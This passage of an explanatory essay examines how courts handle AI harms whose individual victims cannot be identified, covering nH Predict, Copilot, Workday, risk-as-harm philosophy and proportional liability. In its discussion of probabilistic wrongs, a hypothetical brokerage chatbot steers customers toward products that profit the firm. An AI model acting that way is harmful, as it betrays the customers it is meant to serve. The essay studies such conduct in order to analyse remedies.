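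A patient who won an appeal has much better evidence than the 90% figure, because an independent reviewer found that the denial in her case was wrong. For everyone else, someone would have to compare the medical file with the program's prediction. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth refused to give patients those predictions, calling them proprietary. In March 2026 a judge ordered the company to produce at least some of the documents the plaintiffs had requested in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

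As of early December 2026, no court has ruled on whether nH Predict wrongly denied anyone care. The court has dismissed most of the original claims, leaving those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. It has not yet certified a class, which would let the named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027.

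The plaintiffs also make a claim for the whole group that doesn't require showing which denials were wrong. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), they argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they were paying for a proper review of their claims and the company used nH Predict instead. If a court accepts that theory, even members who never filed an insurance claim will have lost money.

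## Whether exposure to a risk is itself a harm

The overpayment theory in the UnitedHealth case would make every policyholder a victim, including those who never filed a claim. A more general argument, that being put at risk is itself a harm, would make every user of a dangerous AI system a victim. On this view, the original health chatbot harmed all 100,000 people who asked it about urgent symptoms, because its advice exposed each of them to a 1% chance of injury. Each could sue over that risk, and nobody would need to identify the 1,000 people the chatbot injured.

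### Why a risk might count as a harm

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, distinguishes outcome harm, such as a broken leg, from risk harm, which is exposure to the chance of an outcome harm. She argues that people have an interest in avoiding both, so someone who exposes them to a risk sets back their interests even if the outcome harm never occurs. Ordinary behaviour gives her argument some support. People pay extra for safer cars, and hardly anyone would let a stranger play Russian roulette with them, even with a five-in-six chance of being unhurt.

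John Oberdiek bases his version on autonomy. According to Jotwell's *Are Risks Wrong?* (2013), a review of his work, he wants an argument that holds even if no injury follows and that doesn't depend on the distress a risk can cause. He argues that people need a range of acceptable options to run their own lives, and that a risk takes safe options away. A hidden trap makes a path unsafe, even for a hiker who goes another way. Similarly, the chatbot's users mistakenly thought they had a safe way to find out whether they needed a hospital.

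*On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (Maheshwari 2021) distinguishes the claim that a risk *is* a harm from the claim that it *has* harmful effects. If a user reads about the 4% failure rate and then lies awake worrying, or pays for a second opinion, that is an effect of the risk. Few people would deny that such effects can be harms, but they happen only to users who learn of the risk, and the failure rate doesn't identify those users.

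### Why it might not

Most writers deny that exposure to a risk is itself a harm. Zhou acknowledges this in *Undesirably risky affairs*, but defends the idea that unwanted risks can harm people. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe (2021) imagines Beth driving home drunk and narrowly missing Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her and walks on just as he would have if she had stayed at home. Rowe accepts that Beth may have wronged Adam, but he thinks the risk didn't harm him, because a harm has to interfere with someone's interests and the risk didn't interfere with any of Adam's.

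Stephen Perry's objection, as an essay in *Lex Loci 2013* presents it, starts from the assumption that earlier events determine everything that happens. Someone with full information could then tell which of the people exposed to a danger it was always going to injure. The others only *seemed* to be at risk, because nobody had that information. Finkelstein can reply that this shows only that the others suffered no outcome harm, and that it assumes without argument that they suffered no risk harm.

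Stefánsson (2024), in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, answers Rowe by appealing to objective probabilities, which don't depend on what anybody knows. His example is a woman with a heart condition that could kill her under enough stress. She never experiences such stress and never learns of the condition. It's at least plausible that she would have been better off with a healthy heart.

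Whether exposure to a risk is itself a harm matters less if imposing a risk can be wrong without being harmful. In *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, Bowen (2021) describes someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping housemate. He argues that risks are rarely, if ever, harmful, so something else must make them morally important. That seems right about the housemate, who has a serious complaint even if the gun doesn't fire. This view would also justify fining a careless chatbot maker without treating every user as injured.

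### Chance and ignorance in a chatbot's answer

The probability that a face-down card is an ace reflects ignorance, since the card already is or isn't one. On the usual interpretation of physics, radioactive decay involves real chance, because nothing beforehand fixes when an atom will decay. A failure rate is a frequency, which doesn't by itself show whether chance or ignorance is involved. Adler (2003) argues in *Risk, Death and Harm* that imposing a risk in this frequency sense should be neither a tort nor a crime if the law requires harm.

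A language model writes its answer in small pieces. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The random numbers normally come from a formula that starts from a value called a seed. Someone who knew the seed, the full input and exactly how the computers would do the arithmetic could in principle predict the whole answer. On Perry's view, then, the risk of a bad answer is only our ignorance of these facts.

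But the probabilities reflect more than an observer's ignorance. The model calculates them, investigators can estimate them by re-running a question, and the maker can change them by retraining the model. A roulette wheel also obeys the laws of physics, yet the casino makes money from its odds. It seems reasonable to treat sampling as chance for practical purposes, although anyone who accepts Perry's argument for roulette should accept it here as well. Some systems take their seeds from electrical noise, which may be truly random, but it would be strange if a user's legal rights depended on the source of the seed.

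A bigger difficulty is that the overall failure rate doesn't show how much of the risk comes from sampling. Suppose there are two versions of the chatbot, each of which gives wrong answers to 4% of users:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it can get wrong | All of them | 4% of them |
| Chance of a wrong answer to such a question | 4% | 100% |
| Users with any chance of a wrong answer | 100,000 | 4,000 |
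| Users who receive a wrong answer | About 4,000 | 4,000 |

With version B, 96,000 users never had any chance of a wrong answer. An observer who didn't know which questions cause trouble would still put each user's chance at 4%, but it's hard to see how the observer's ignorance harmed anyone. Investigators can tell the versions apart by re-running questions. If they ran 1,000 users' questions 100 times each, version A would get about 983 of them wrong at least once, while version B would get only about 40 wrong. Real chatbots probably fall in between. So even if exposure to a risk is a harm, a 4% failure rate doesn't prove that every user was harmed.

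### Before and after a right answer

The argument that risk is itself a harm is strongest in Version A. Until the chatbot answers, all 100,000 users face the same 1% chance of injury from its advice. If a lasting injury costs $100,000, that chance amounts to a loss of about $1,000 per user. Paying every user for that loss would cost $100 million, the same as paying the 1,000 injured people in full. A court would have to choose between the two methods, because using both would make the maker pay $200 million for $100 million of damage. *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, by Handfield and Pisciotta, defends David McCarthy's proposal to base liability on imposing risk. It responds to critics, including Perry, who think such ideas conflict with negligence law.

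A moment later, 96,000 of the users receive correct answers. The chatbot no longer poses any danger to them, and they are no worse off than if they had never used it. (The 1,920 of them who delay care would have done so anyway.) Supporters of risk harm have to say that these users were harmed for a few seconds, as they would be by a brief pain. That view is coherent, but people feel even a brief pain, and these users noticed nothing. Oberdiek could say that they lacked a safe option during those seconds, but nothing they did afterward turned out worse because of it.

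The objectors have the better argument, at least on whether the maker owes these users money. If the maker paid every user $1,000, $96 million would go to people who had received good advice, while each injured person would get $1,000 for a $100,000 loss. The 4,000 who received wrong answers have a stronger complaint, because their chance of injury has risen to one in four and the danger may last for days.

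Treating risk as the harm can work against users. Suppose right answers had rescued 1,200 of the people who would otherwise have delayed care. Total injuries would be 1,800, so using the chatbot would have cut each person's risk from 2% to 1.8%. Compared with having no chatbot, everyone would have gained from the exposure, including the 1,000 people it injured. To complain about the risk, the injured people would have to compare the chatbot with a safer one that its maker should have built.

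### Damages for the past, orders for the future

In *Negligence Without Harm* (2023), Adar and Perry (Ronen, not Stephen) propose letting people sue over unreasonable risk in itself. They are arguing against the requirement that a plaintiff has suffered harm, which courts and scholars generally treat as basic to tort law. Some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery, but those patients have usually suffered the bad outcome as well.

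The US Supreme Court largely settled this question for federal cases in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit agency, compared people's first and last names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, and put an alert on the file of anyone whose name matched. The case covered 8,185 people with misleading alerts. Over seven months, TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to potential creditors, and the Court held that only those people had standing to claim damages for the alerts. It compared the other 6,332 alerts to a defamatory letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer.

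The 6,332 class members argued that TransUnion might have sent their reports at any time. The majority answered with an example much like Rowe's, in which a woman drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely. Ordinarily, she would have no reason to sue. Justice Thomas, dissenting, pointed out that TransUnion had sent nearly a quarter of the alerts in seven months, and asked what percentage would be enough. The majority thought the plaintiffs had failed to prove a serious risk, but its main point was that a risk that never came true can't support damages on its own, however large the risk.

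Under the Court's ruling, people may still seek an injunction, an order to stop or change some conduct, if the risk of harm is imminent and substantial. They may also claim damages if the risk caused them some separate, concrete harm, a condition that resembles Maheshwari's distinction between a risk and its effects. But a chatbot user who paid for a check-up after reading about the 4% failure rate might lose, because the Court held in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) that people can't create standing by spending money to guard against a hypothetical harm that isn't "certainly impending". These limits apply only in federal courts, so some state courts may be more receptive to such claims.

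In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, the national forests case, much depended on whether risk counts as a harm. The government had exempted small sales of fire-damaged timber from public notice and appeal. The Sierra Club, one of the groups suing, had more than 700,000 members, and Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought the sales would almost certainly affect some of them. He wrote that people can be sure snow will fall in New England this winter without knowing which towns will get it. Justice Scalia replied for the majority that the Court had excused groups from naming an injured member only where the conduct affected *every* member.

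After *TransUnion*, exposure to a risk can support only an injunction, and the risk must be substantial for each person who bases a claim on it. If exposure were itself an injury, it would often be easy to show that particular people had been injured.

### One per cent of Copilot's suggestions

In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers used the measured rate at which an AI system copied code to argue that they were at risk. GitHub hosts software projects, and its Copilot tool suggests code using a language model trained on public projects on the site. Many of those projects have licences that require anyone who copies the code to include the author's name, a copyright notice and the licence terms. The programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging that Copilot sometimes copied code without including these. They cited internal GitHub research that reportedly found that Copilot reproduced code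 from its training data "about 1% of the time".

The plaintiffs' first complaint about Copilot gave several examples of copied code, but none of it was theirs. Judge Jon Tigar of the Northern District of California therefore held, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2023), that they had no standing to claim damages over their code. They had argued that so many people used Copilot that it was a "virtual certainty" it would display any particular plaintiff's code. Tigar replied that this didn't show Copilot had already displayed theirs.

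Tigar did let the plaintiffs seek an injunction, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code in the future. He relied on the 1% figure, the allegation that the training data included every public GitHub project, and the examples of copying. The defendants wanted the plaintiffs to say how common their code was and how likely a user was to enter a prompt that produced it. Tigar thought that was too much to ask at such an early stage, when only the defendants knew how the tools worked.

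That was fair at the time, but those facts greatly affect the size of the risk. Suppose a coding tool makes a million suggestions a year that match code in its training data, which includes code by a million programmers. If the matches are spread randomly among the programmers, the tool will copy about 63% of them at least once. If the overall rate is the same but 900,000 of the matches come from the 10,000 most popular programmers, it will copy only about 10% of the rest.

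Before the Northern District of California issued its *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), three of the five plaintiffs had shown Copilot reproducing their own code almost word for word, some by typing in the opening lines and letting Copilot continue. The defendants said that the plaintiffs had manufactured their injury and that no real user would enter such prompts. "Maybe so," Judge Tigar wrote, but standing didn't require a real user to enter them, and the three could seek damages. The other two could still seek only an injunction. Tigar was more lenient about invented prompts than the judge in Getty's case, who had to decide what real users had seen, but he was deciding only who could sue.

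He also dismissed the claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which in certain circumstances forbids removing or altering copyright information such as an author's name. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 16 September in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026). According to a summary by the court's staff, the three judges agreed that the programmers had standing, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. But the judges held that the Act didn't cover what the programmers described. On the facts alleged, Copilot creates new code that never included an author's name, rather than removing the name from a copy of existing code.

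*Doe v. Github* (2026), an article by CCIA, a trade group that had supported the defendants, notes that similar code can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed the information. The programmers' two contract claims remain. But even a rate of 50% wouldn't have helped their Copyright Act claim, because the court found nothing unlawful in the conduct the rate measured.

In 2024, the news site Raw Story and another publisher sued OpenAI in a New York federal court for stripping copyright information from articles it had used in training. The judge applied *TransUnion* and found the injury too abstract, as Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti Circumvention Claims*. The publishers had cited statistics on plagiarism by an earlier version of ChatGPT, but these didn't persuade her that there was a substantial risk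 of the current version copying one of their articles.

### Paying for medical tests

American courts come closest to compensating people for a risk when they award the cost of *medical monitoring*, which means regular tests for a disease that may develop later. *Friends for All Children v. Lockheed* (1984) concerned a plane that crashed while carrying orphans out of Vietnam. The survivors might have suffered brain damage from the crash and the loss of cabin pressure. A federal appeal court held that Lockheed, the plane's maker, could have to pay for examinations before anyone proved that a particular child was injured. The court reasoned that, similarly, a careless motorcyclist who knocks a man down should pay for sensible tests for a head injury even if doctors find nothing.

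Courts that award the cost of medical check-ups to people exposed to a risk don't necessarily accept that the risk itself is a harm. In *Ayers v. Jackson Township* (1987), New Jersey's highest court let residents who had drunk contaminated water recover the cost of check-ups, but refused to compensate them for the unquantified extra risk of disease. On this approach, the loss is the cost of check-ups that the defendant's carelessness made necessary.

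US states disagree about whether people without a physical injury can claim the cost of medical monitoring. California allows these claims, and its courts consider how much the exposure raised the person's risk, how serious the disease is and whether finding it early would help. New York's highest court refused in 2013 to create a separate claim for smokers who had no symptoms. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the US Supreme Court refused a lump sum for monitoring to a railway worker who had breathed in asbestos but had no symptoms, partly because tens of millions of people might have had similar exposures.

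Monitoring could suit some victims of the health chatbot. Someone it wrongly told to ignore chest pain may have had a small heart attack without realising it, and a scan could find the damage. If the logs survive and a scan costs $500, testing only the 4,000 people who received wrong answers would cost $2 million. Without the logs, the only option would be to test all 100,000 users, for $50 million. A court would then have to decide whether a 4% chance of having received a wrong answer justified a scan, which would depend partly on how many people the scans were likely to help.

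## Liability to a group whose injured members cannot be told apart

A scan can reveal an unnoticed heart attack, but no medical test can show whether someone who reached hospital too late would have gone sooner without the chatbot's advice. Without logs, the 1,000 people whom the original chatbot injured have the same evidence as the 2,000 who would have been injured anyway. Lawyers call such people indeterminate plaintiffs and have argued about them for decades, most famously in the Agent Orange litigation.

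American forces sprayed Agent Orange, a herbicide contaminated with dioxin, during the Vietnam War. Veterans later blamed it for cancers, other illnesses and birth defects in their children, and sued the companies that made it. Nearly all of these illnesses also occur in people who were never exposed to the herbicide, and few veterans knew how much they had been exposed to. In May 1984, hours before trial, seven companies settled with the whole class for $180 million. Judge Jack Weinstein, who approved the settlement, thought it nearly impossible for any individual veteran to prove that the herbicide had caused his illness.

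The settlement money went to veterans who were totally disabled and to the families of veterans who had died, and none of them had to prove what had caused the illness. About 52,000 of them received an average of $3,800. Nearly 300 veterans had left the class to pursue their own claims. Weinstein threw out those claims in 1985 because none of the veterans could show that Agent Orange had made him ill.

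### A third of the loss for everyone

In the same year as the settlement, the legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed that courts use *proportional liability* in mass exposure cases. Each claimant would receive their full loss multiplied by the probability that the defendant caused it, even if that probability was below one half. He wanted courts to do this for whole groups through class actions, since the probability comes from group data.

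If each lasting injury costs $90,000, the chatbot's advice did $90 million of damage to 1,000 people. Rosenberg's rule would divide that sum equally among all 3,000 injured users, giving each $30,000. The table compares this rule with the usual all-or-nothing rule, for the original chatbot and for the worse version that gives wrong advice in 12% of urgent conversations. It assumes that a court applying the usual rule would accept a probability above one half as enough proof on its own.

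| | Original chatbot | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Injured users | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Injured because of the advice | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Damage done by the advice | $90 million | $270 million |
| Maker pays under all-or-nothing | $0 | $450 million |
| Maker pays under proportional liability | $90 million | $270 million |
| Each injured user gets under proportional liability | $30,000 | $54,000 |

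The case for proportional liability as a deterrent is strong. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the maker of the original chatbot would save no damages by spending $20 million on a fix that prevented all 1,000 injuries. The maker of the worse version has plenty of reason to improve it, but only until the relative risk falls to 2. Preventing the remaining 2,000 injuries would save the maker nothing. Under Rosenberg's rule, every injury it prevents saves it $90,000. (In a negligence case, the bill for the original version would be $67.5 million, leaving out the 250 people whom a careful maker's chatbot would still have injured.)

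Proportional liability can misallocate more money than the all-or-nothing rule. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the original chatbot's 1,000 victims each receive $90,000 too little, for a total error of $90 million. Under proportional liability, they each receive $60,000 too little, and 2,000 other people each receive $30,000 they were not owed, for a total error of $120 million. The legal scholar David Kaye showed in 1982 that the average error under proportional liability is never smaller than under the all-or-nothing rule. If each claimant has a probability *p* and a loss *L*, the average error is 2*p*(1 − *p*)*L* under proportional liability and *L* times the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p* under all-or-nothing.

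But adding up dollars treats one error of $90,000 as no worse than three of $30,000, and most people would rather lose a third of what they are owed than all of it. The all-or-nothing rule also makes every mistake in the maker's favour, because all 3,000 claims have the same probability. In a run of unrelated lawsuits, by contrast, a company that wrongly wins some cases will wrongly lose others. The maker pays exactly the total it owes under proportional liability.

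Judges generally refuse to add up weak claims. Porat and Posner, in *Aggregation and Law*, describe a plaintiff with two independent claims, each 40% likely to be valid. The chance that at least one is valid is 64% (1 − 0.6²), yet the plaintiff will usually lose on both. Porat and Posner find numerous exceptions, but American courts have not made proportional liability a general rule for injuries like the veterans'. The House of Lords adopted a version of it for mesothelioma in *Barker v Corus* (2006), where each employer had to pay only for its share of the risk, but Parliament reversed that within three months.

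### Who has a right to object

Many philosophers of tort law think its purpose is corrective justice, in which a wrongdoer repairs the loss of the person they wronged. Ernest Weinrib, the best-known defender of this view, treats a lawsuit as a relation between one doer and one sufferer. Rosenberg's rule fits this view badly because two thirds of the money goes to people the maker did not wrong, and the people it did wrong get a third of what it owes them.

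A supporter can reply that the all-or-nothing rule is worse by the same standard, since it repairs none of the 1,000 losses and lets the maker keep the $90 million. That's a good answer to anyone who thinks the claimants should lose, but it doesn't show that the 2,000 have any right to a share. If deterrence is the aim, the money could just as well go to a hospital or the state. Rosenberg was fairly open about this, and called his proposal a "public law" vision of the tort system.

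Average payments also raise objections about fair procedure. The maker may want to argue that a particular user ignored the advice, and a user with better evidence than the rest may not want the average. Someone with a saved chat that shows a wrong answer has a 93% chance of being a victim, so her proportional share would be about $83,000, and she would have good reason to refuse an average payment of $30,000.

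Letting her leave the group solves her problem but can reduce the correct share for everyone who remains. Suppose the maker has no logs, but half of the injured users saved their chats. Of these 1,500 people, 540 have a wrong answer on record, and they leave to claim $83,000 each. The other 960 have a right answer on record and an incentive not to disclose it. If they stay in the group, it has 2,460 members, of whom only about 540 are victims, and the correct share falls to about $18,000. If the court makes everyone disclose what they saved and excludes the 960, the share returns to $30,000. A proportional scheme therefore needs a way to make claimants disclose evidence against themselves.

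The size of each share also depends on how many people were studied. With 1,000 chatbot users and 1,000 other people, the confidence interval given earlier for the relative risk would mean a share of anywhere from nothing to about $55,000. With 100,000 people in each group, the range would narrow to between about $27,000 and $33,000.

### Unknown makers and lost chances

Courts have accepted proportional payments more readily when the claimant was certainly a victim and the doubt was about which defendant had caused the injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell blamed her cancer on DES, a drug that doctors had given to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made it, and decades later she couldn't find out whose product her mother had taken. California's highest court let her sue several of the makers, provided that together they had supplied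 a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it hadn't made the drug her mother took.

The arithmetic of market-share liability resembles Rosenberg's. A company with 20% of the market pays 20% of each victim's loss, so over many cases it pays for about as much harm as it did. But every payment goes to someone whom the drug injured, so the corrective-justice objection has much less force. Courts have mostly limited the rule to interchangeable products, such as DES pills with the same formula. A user who can't remember which of five chatbots misled her would have trouble using the rule, because the five would have given different answers.

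*Loss of chance* deals with uncertainty about what would have happened to one known person. Kimiyoshi Matsuyama died of stomach cancer after his doctor, Neil Birnbaum, failed to order the right tests. The jury found that he had a 37.5% chance of survival when the doctor was first negligent. Under the ordinary rule his family would lose, because he would probably have died anyway. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), Massachusetts's highest court upheld an award of $328,125 for the lost chance, 37.5% of the jury's $875,000 valuation of the full loss.

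The court treated the chance itself as what Matsuyama had lost, and he still had to prove on the balance of probabilities that the negligence caused him to lose it. It also limited its decision to medical malpractice. England's House of Lords had refused a similar claim in *Gregg v Scott* three years earlier. A chatbot user with a log could make a comparable argument if she had only a 40% chance of recovery even with prompt care. A user with no log is in a weaker position, because she can't show that she received bad advice.

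### When a sample can stand for a group

Advocates for victims of mass torts have also looked to trials by sampling. *Random Sampling of and in Adjudications* (2025) ranks these trials second among their hopes, well behind the class action.

The boldest American example is *Hilao v. Estate of Marcos* (1996), a case about torture, killings and disappearances under Ferdinand Marcos, the former president of the Philippines. A jury had already found his estate liable, and nearly 10,000 people had filed claims. The trial court drew a random sample of 137 claims, and a special master reviewed depositions in those cases and recommended accepting 131, or 96%. With a sample that size, the true share of valid claims was probably between 91% and 98%. A jury then set damages for the whole class, guided by the averages in the sample and a deduction for the proportion of invalid claims. The Ninth Circuit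 upheld the method over a dissent, reasoning that the estate's legitimate interest was in the total it had to pay, not in who received it.

That reasoning would help Rosenberg, but sampling in *Hilao* saved the court the work of collecting evidence on each claim. Given enough time, the court could have heard all the claims and worked out which were valid. Sampling can't replace evidence that doesn't exist, and without logs, investigators could interview every one of the chatbot's 3,000 injured users and still not know which 1,000 it had injured.

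Other courts were less willing to extrapolate from a sample. In 1998 the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeal court, rejected a plan to try 160 asbestos cases and apply the results to about 2,000 more. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue the retailer together over pay and promotion. Wal-Mart had left those decisions to thousands of local managers, and the majority saw no common reason behind them. The Ninth Circuit had suggested trying a sample of the women's claims and multiplying the average award by the number of women likely to have valid claims. Justice Scalia called this "Trial by Formula" and held that Wal-Mart was entitled to defend itself against each woman's claim for back pay. *Artificially Intelligent Class Actions* proposes to answer this objection by having machine-learning software decide the questions specific to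 each member. That might work where the files contain the answers but having people read them all would be too expensive.

*Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016) shows when a sample is acceptable as evidence. Workers at a pork plant in Iowa wanted pay for time spent putting on and taking off protective gear, which Tyson hadn't recorded. Their expert made 744 video observations and calculated averages of 18 minutes a day in one group of departments and 21.25 in another. A second expert added these averages to the timesheets of more than 3,000 workers to see who had worked unpaid overtime, and the jury awarded $2.9 million. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict. It asked whether each worker could have relied on the same sample if he had sued alone. These workers could, partly because an earlier decision allowed reasonable estimates when an employer had failed to keep legally required records.

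The original chatbot's users would fail this test. One user couldn't win with a probability of one in three, so 3,000 users couldn't win together with it. Users of the worse version, at 60%, might pass in a court that accepts a doubled risk as proof. An average also describes the meat workers better than it describes the chatbot's users. Everyone in a department put on similar gear, so 18 minutes was probably close to right for most of them, whereas no user suffered a third of an injury. Even in Tyson's case, some workers had no unpaid overtime. Chief Justice Roberts wrote separately that the award could not stand if there was no way to keep it from going to uninjured people, an objection that would defeat Rosenberg's rule.

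### From a proven pattern to one person

Discrimination law offers another way to get from a group to its members, by shifting the burden of proof. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the government accused a trucking company of keeping Black and Hispanic workers out of its best driving jobs. In 1971, eight of the company's 1,828 long-distance drivers were Black, all hired after the litigation began. The government also presented more than 40 specific instances of discrimination. The Supreme Court held that once the government had proved a pattern of discrimination, courts should presume that each minority applicant had been a victim. To rebut that presumption, the company had to show that it had turned the person down for a lawful reason.

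The same presumption would give a chatbot maker a strong reason to keep records. Suppose a court presumed that the advice had caused every user's injury unless the maker proved otherwise. Without logs, the maker could not rebut any claim and would pay for all 3,000 injuries, or $270 million. With logs, it could rebut the claims of the 1,920 people who got right answers and would pay the other 1,080 about $97 million. The presumption made sense in *Teamsters* because the company was in the best position to know why it had rejected somebody. It would be harsh on a maker that had deleted its logs for good privacy reasons, since that maker would pay three times the damage it did.

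*McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) had the opposite result. Warren McCleskey, a Black man, was on death row in Georgia for killing a white police officer. He relied on a study in which David Baldus and two colleagues examined more than 2,000 murder cases in the state. After adjusting for 39 non-racial factors, they found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. The Supreme Court assumed the study was sound but held, by five votes to four, that it didn't prove anyone had discriminated in McCleskey's own case.

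McCleskey lost even though the effect was large. Treated roughly as a relative risk, 4.3 would mean that about three in four of the death sentences for killing white victims depended on the victim's race. But McCleskey had to prove deliberate discrimination, and the majority stressed that a different jury had decided each case on its own facts. It also thought that the state had no practical way to answer the statistics, because jurors can't ordinarily testify about their reasons. By contrast, when a company runs one program on every applicant, that program may have made all the decisions, and its maker can test it. Proof that a program is biased still doesn't prove that anyone meant it to be, so these differences help plaintiffs mainly under laws that forbid unjustified discriminatory effects.

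### When there is no single fair answer

In the Agent Orange cases, each veteran's illness had a cause, even if nobody could discover it. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, argued in 2026 that in some AI cases there may be no fact about what caused an individual's harm, even an undiscoverable one. He uses the term *probabilistic wrongs* for wrongs that statistics can reveal in a group but are difficult or impossible to prove for any one member.

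One of his examples, based on a lawsuit against Google, is a video platform that screens uploads with a machine-learning filter. The evidence shows that the filter rejects Black creators' videos about 20% more often than similar videos by other people. If a fair filter would have rejected 1,000 of the Black creators' videos, this one rejects 1,200, so there is a one-in-six chance that bias caused any given rejection.

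Putting all 1,200 videos through a fair filter may not identify the 200, because engineers can usually build several models that perform equally well overall but give different results in particular cases. Two fair filters might each pass 200 of the rejected videos, with only 50 passing both. Another 300 would then pass one filter and fail the other. For those 300, whether bias made the difference depends on which fair filter the company would have used. If it never planned to use either, the question may have no answer.

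Re-running stored data works better when there is something to check the results against. Wilf-Townsend also describes a carelessly designed cancer-screening program whose patients' data still exist. Running an acceptable program on those data could identify the patients whose cancers it would have caught. Acceptable programs may miss different tumours, but whether a patient had cancer doesn't depend on which program the court chooses. "Suitable for the platform" is a looser standard, and fair filters can reasonably produce different results when applying it.

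His other main example adds randomness. A brokerage's chatbot must act in its customers' interests, but it steers 5,000 of them towards products that earn the firm more, when an unbiased chatbot would have recommended those products to 4,000. Either chatbot might give the same customer different recommendations on different days. Wilf-Townsend suggests a remedy much like Rosenberg's, in which the court calculates the damages for 1,000 people and awards each of the 5,000 a 20% share. He accepts that nobody would be fully compensated and that 4,000 people would get money they arguably don't deserve. Judges have been reluctant to invent such a rule for mass torts, so he looks to new AI legislation to create it.

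Re-runs could make each customer's share more accurate. If the firm's chatbot recommends the expensive fund to one customer in 90 of 100 re-runs, and an honest version does so in 10, her share should be 80/90, or 89%. If both versions recommend it to another customer in 60 of 100 re-runs, he should get nothing. The parties would still have to agree on which honest version to use, and the calculation assumes that the firm's bias never steered anyone away from the expensive fund. But if a court can estimate how the bias changed each person's odds, it has less reason to give everyone the same average share.

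Wilf-Townsend also expects AI to affect whether people can sue together. When one program, such as a hiring tool, replaces many human decision-makers, everyone it assessed has something in common. But a class action becomes harder when a chatbot replaces a standard leaflet, because customers who once received the same words now have thousands of different conversations.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

A federal case in San Francisco is testing several of these ideas. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through companies using Workday's software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023. According to Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, the judge rejected claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice falls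 more heavily on a protected group. Rejections alone prove little because, according to the plaintiffs, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or fewer than eight for every 100 applications.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which resembles a class action except that people must opt in. Workday argued that the applicants had different qualifications and had applied to different employers. Judge Rita Lin replied that they shared one question, whether Workday's AI recommendations disadvantaged people over 40, and that it could be answered with statistics about the whole group. She also quoted the Supreme Court's remark in *Dukes* that a challenge to a biased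 test given to every applicant would be suitable for a class action.

For the purpose of seeking an injunction, Lin treated having to compete on unequal terms as the injury. An applicant doesn't have to show that she would have got the job, or even that she was qualified for it. The problem of the indeterminate plaintiff therefore arises only when the court considers money, which Lin suggested it could decide person by person. In a hypothetical case, a tool cuts older applicants' chance of an interview from 10% to 8%. If 1,000 older applicants apply, all of them compete on unequal terms and 920 get no interview, but only 20 of the 920 lost one because of the tool. Each of the 920 has about a 2% chance of being one of the 20.

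The plaintiffs have also struggled to get the data for a group statistic. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that Workday's own bias tests were privileged, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' records on applicants. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) adds that the court decided in July that Workday did not possess those records, even though they sit on its servers. Some of the employers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for them.

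In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that no evidence shows its AI ever scored most of those people, and that the plaintiffs' expert had no data on age and gave no opinion on causation.

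Workday also argues from the baseline, saying that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. If a proper comparison confirmed that, it would suggest that the features made little difference. But most applications fail at any employer, so a modest bias would hardly show in a collection of personal accounts. Detecting it would require comparing interview rates for older and younger applicants at employers with and without the features.

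No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. In July 2026, Lin refused to let the company immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She will hear arguments over the classes and the collective on 9 March 2027.

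## Breaches of law that need no identified victim

A regulator can often avoid the problem of the indeterminate plaintiff, because what it has to prove about a product, practice or advertisement may be the failure rate itself. The problem tends to return when the regulator asks for money, because courts often set penalties by counting violations, and someone has to decide what to count.

### Products that fail too often

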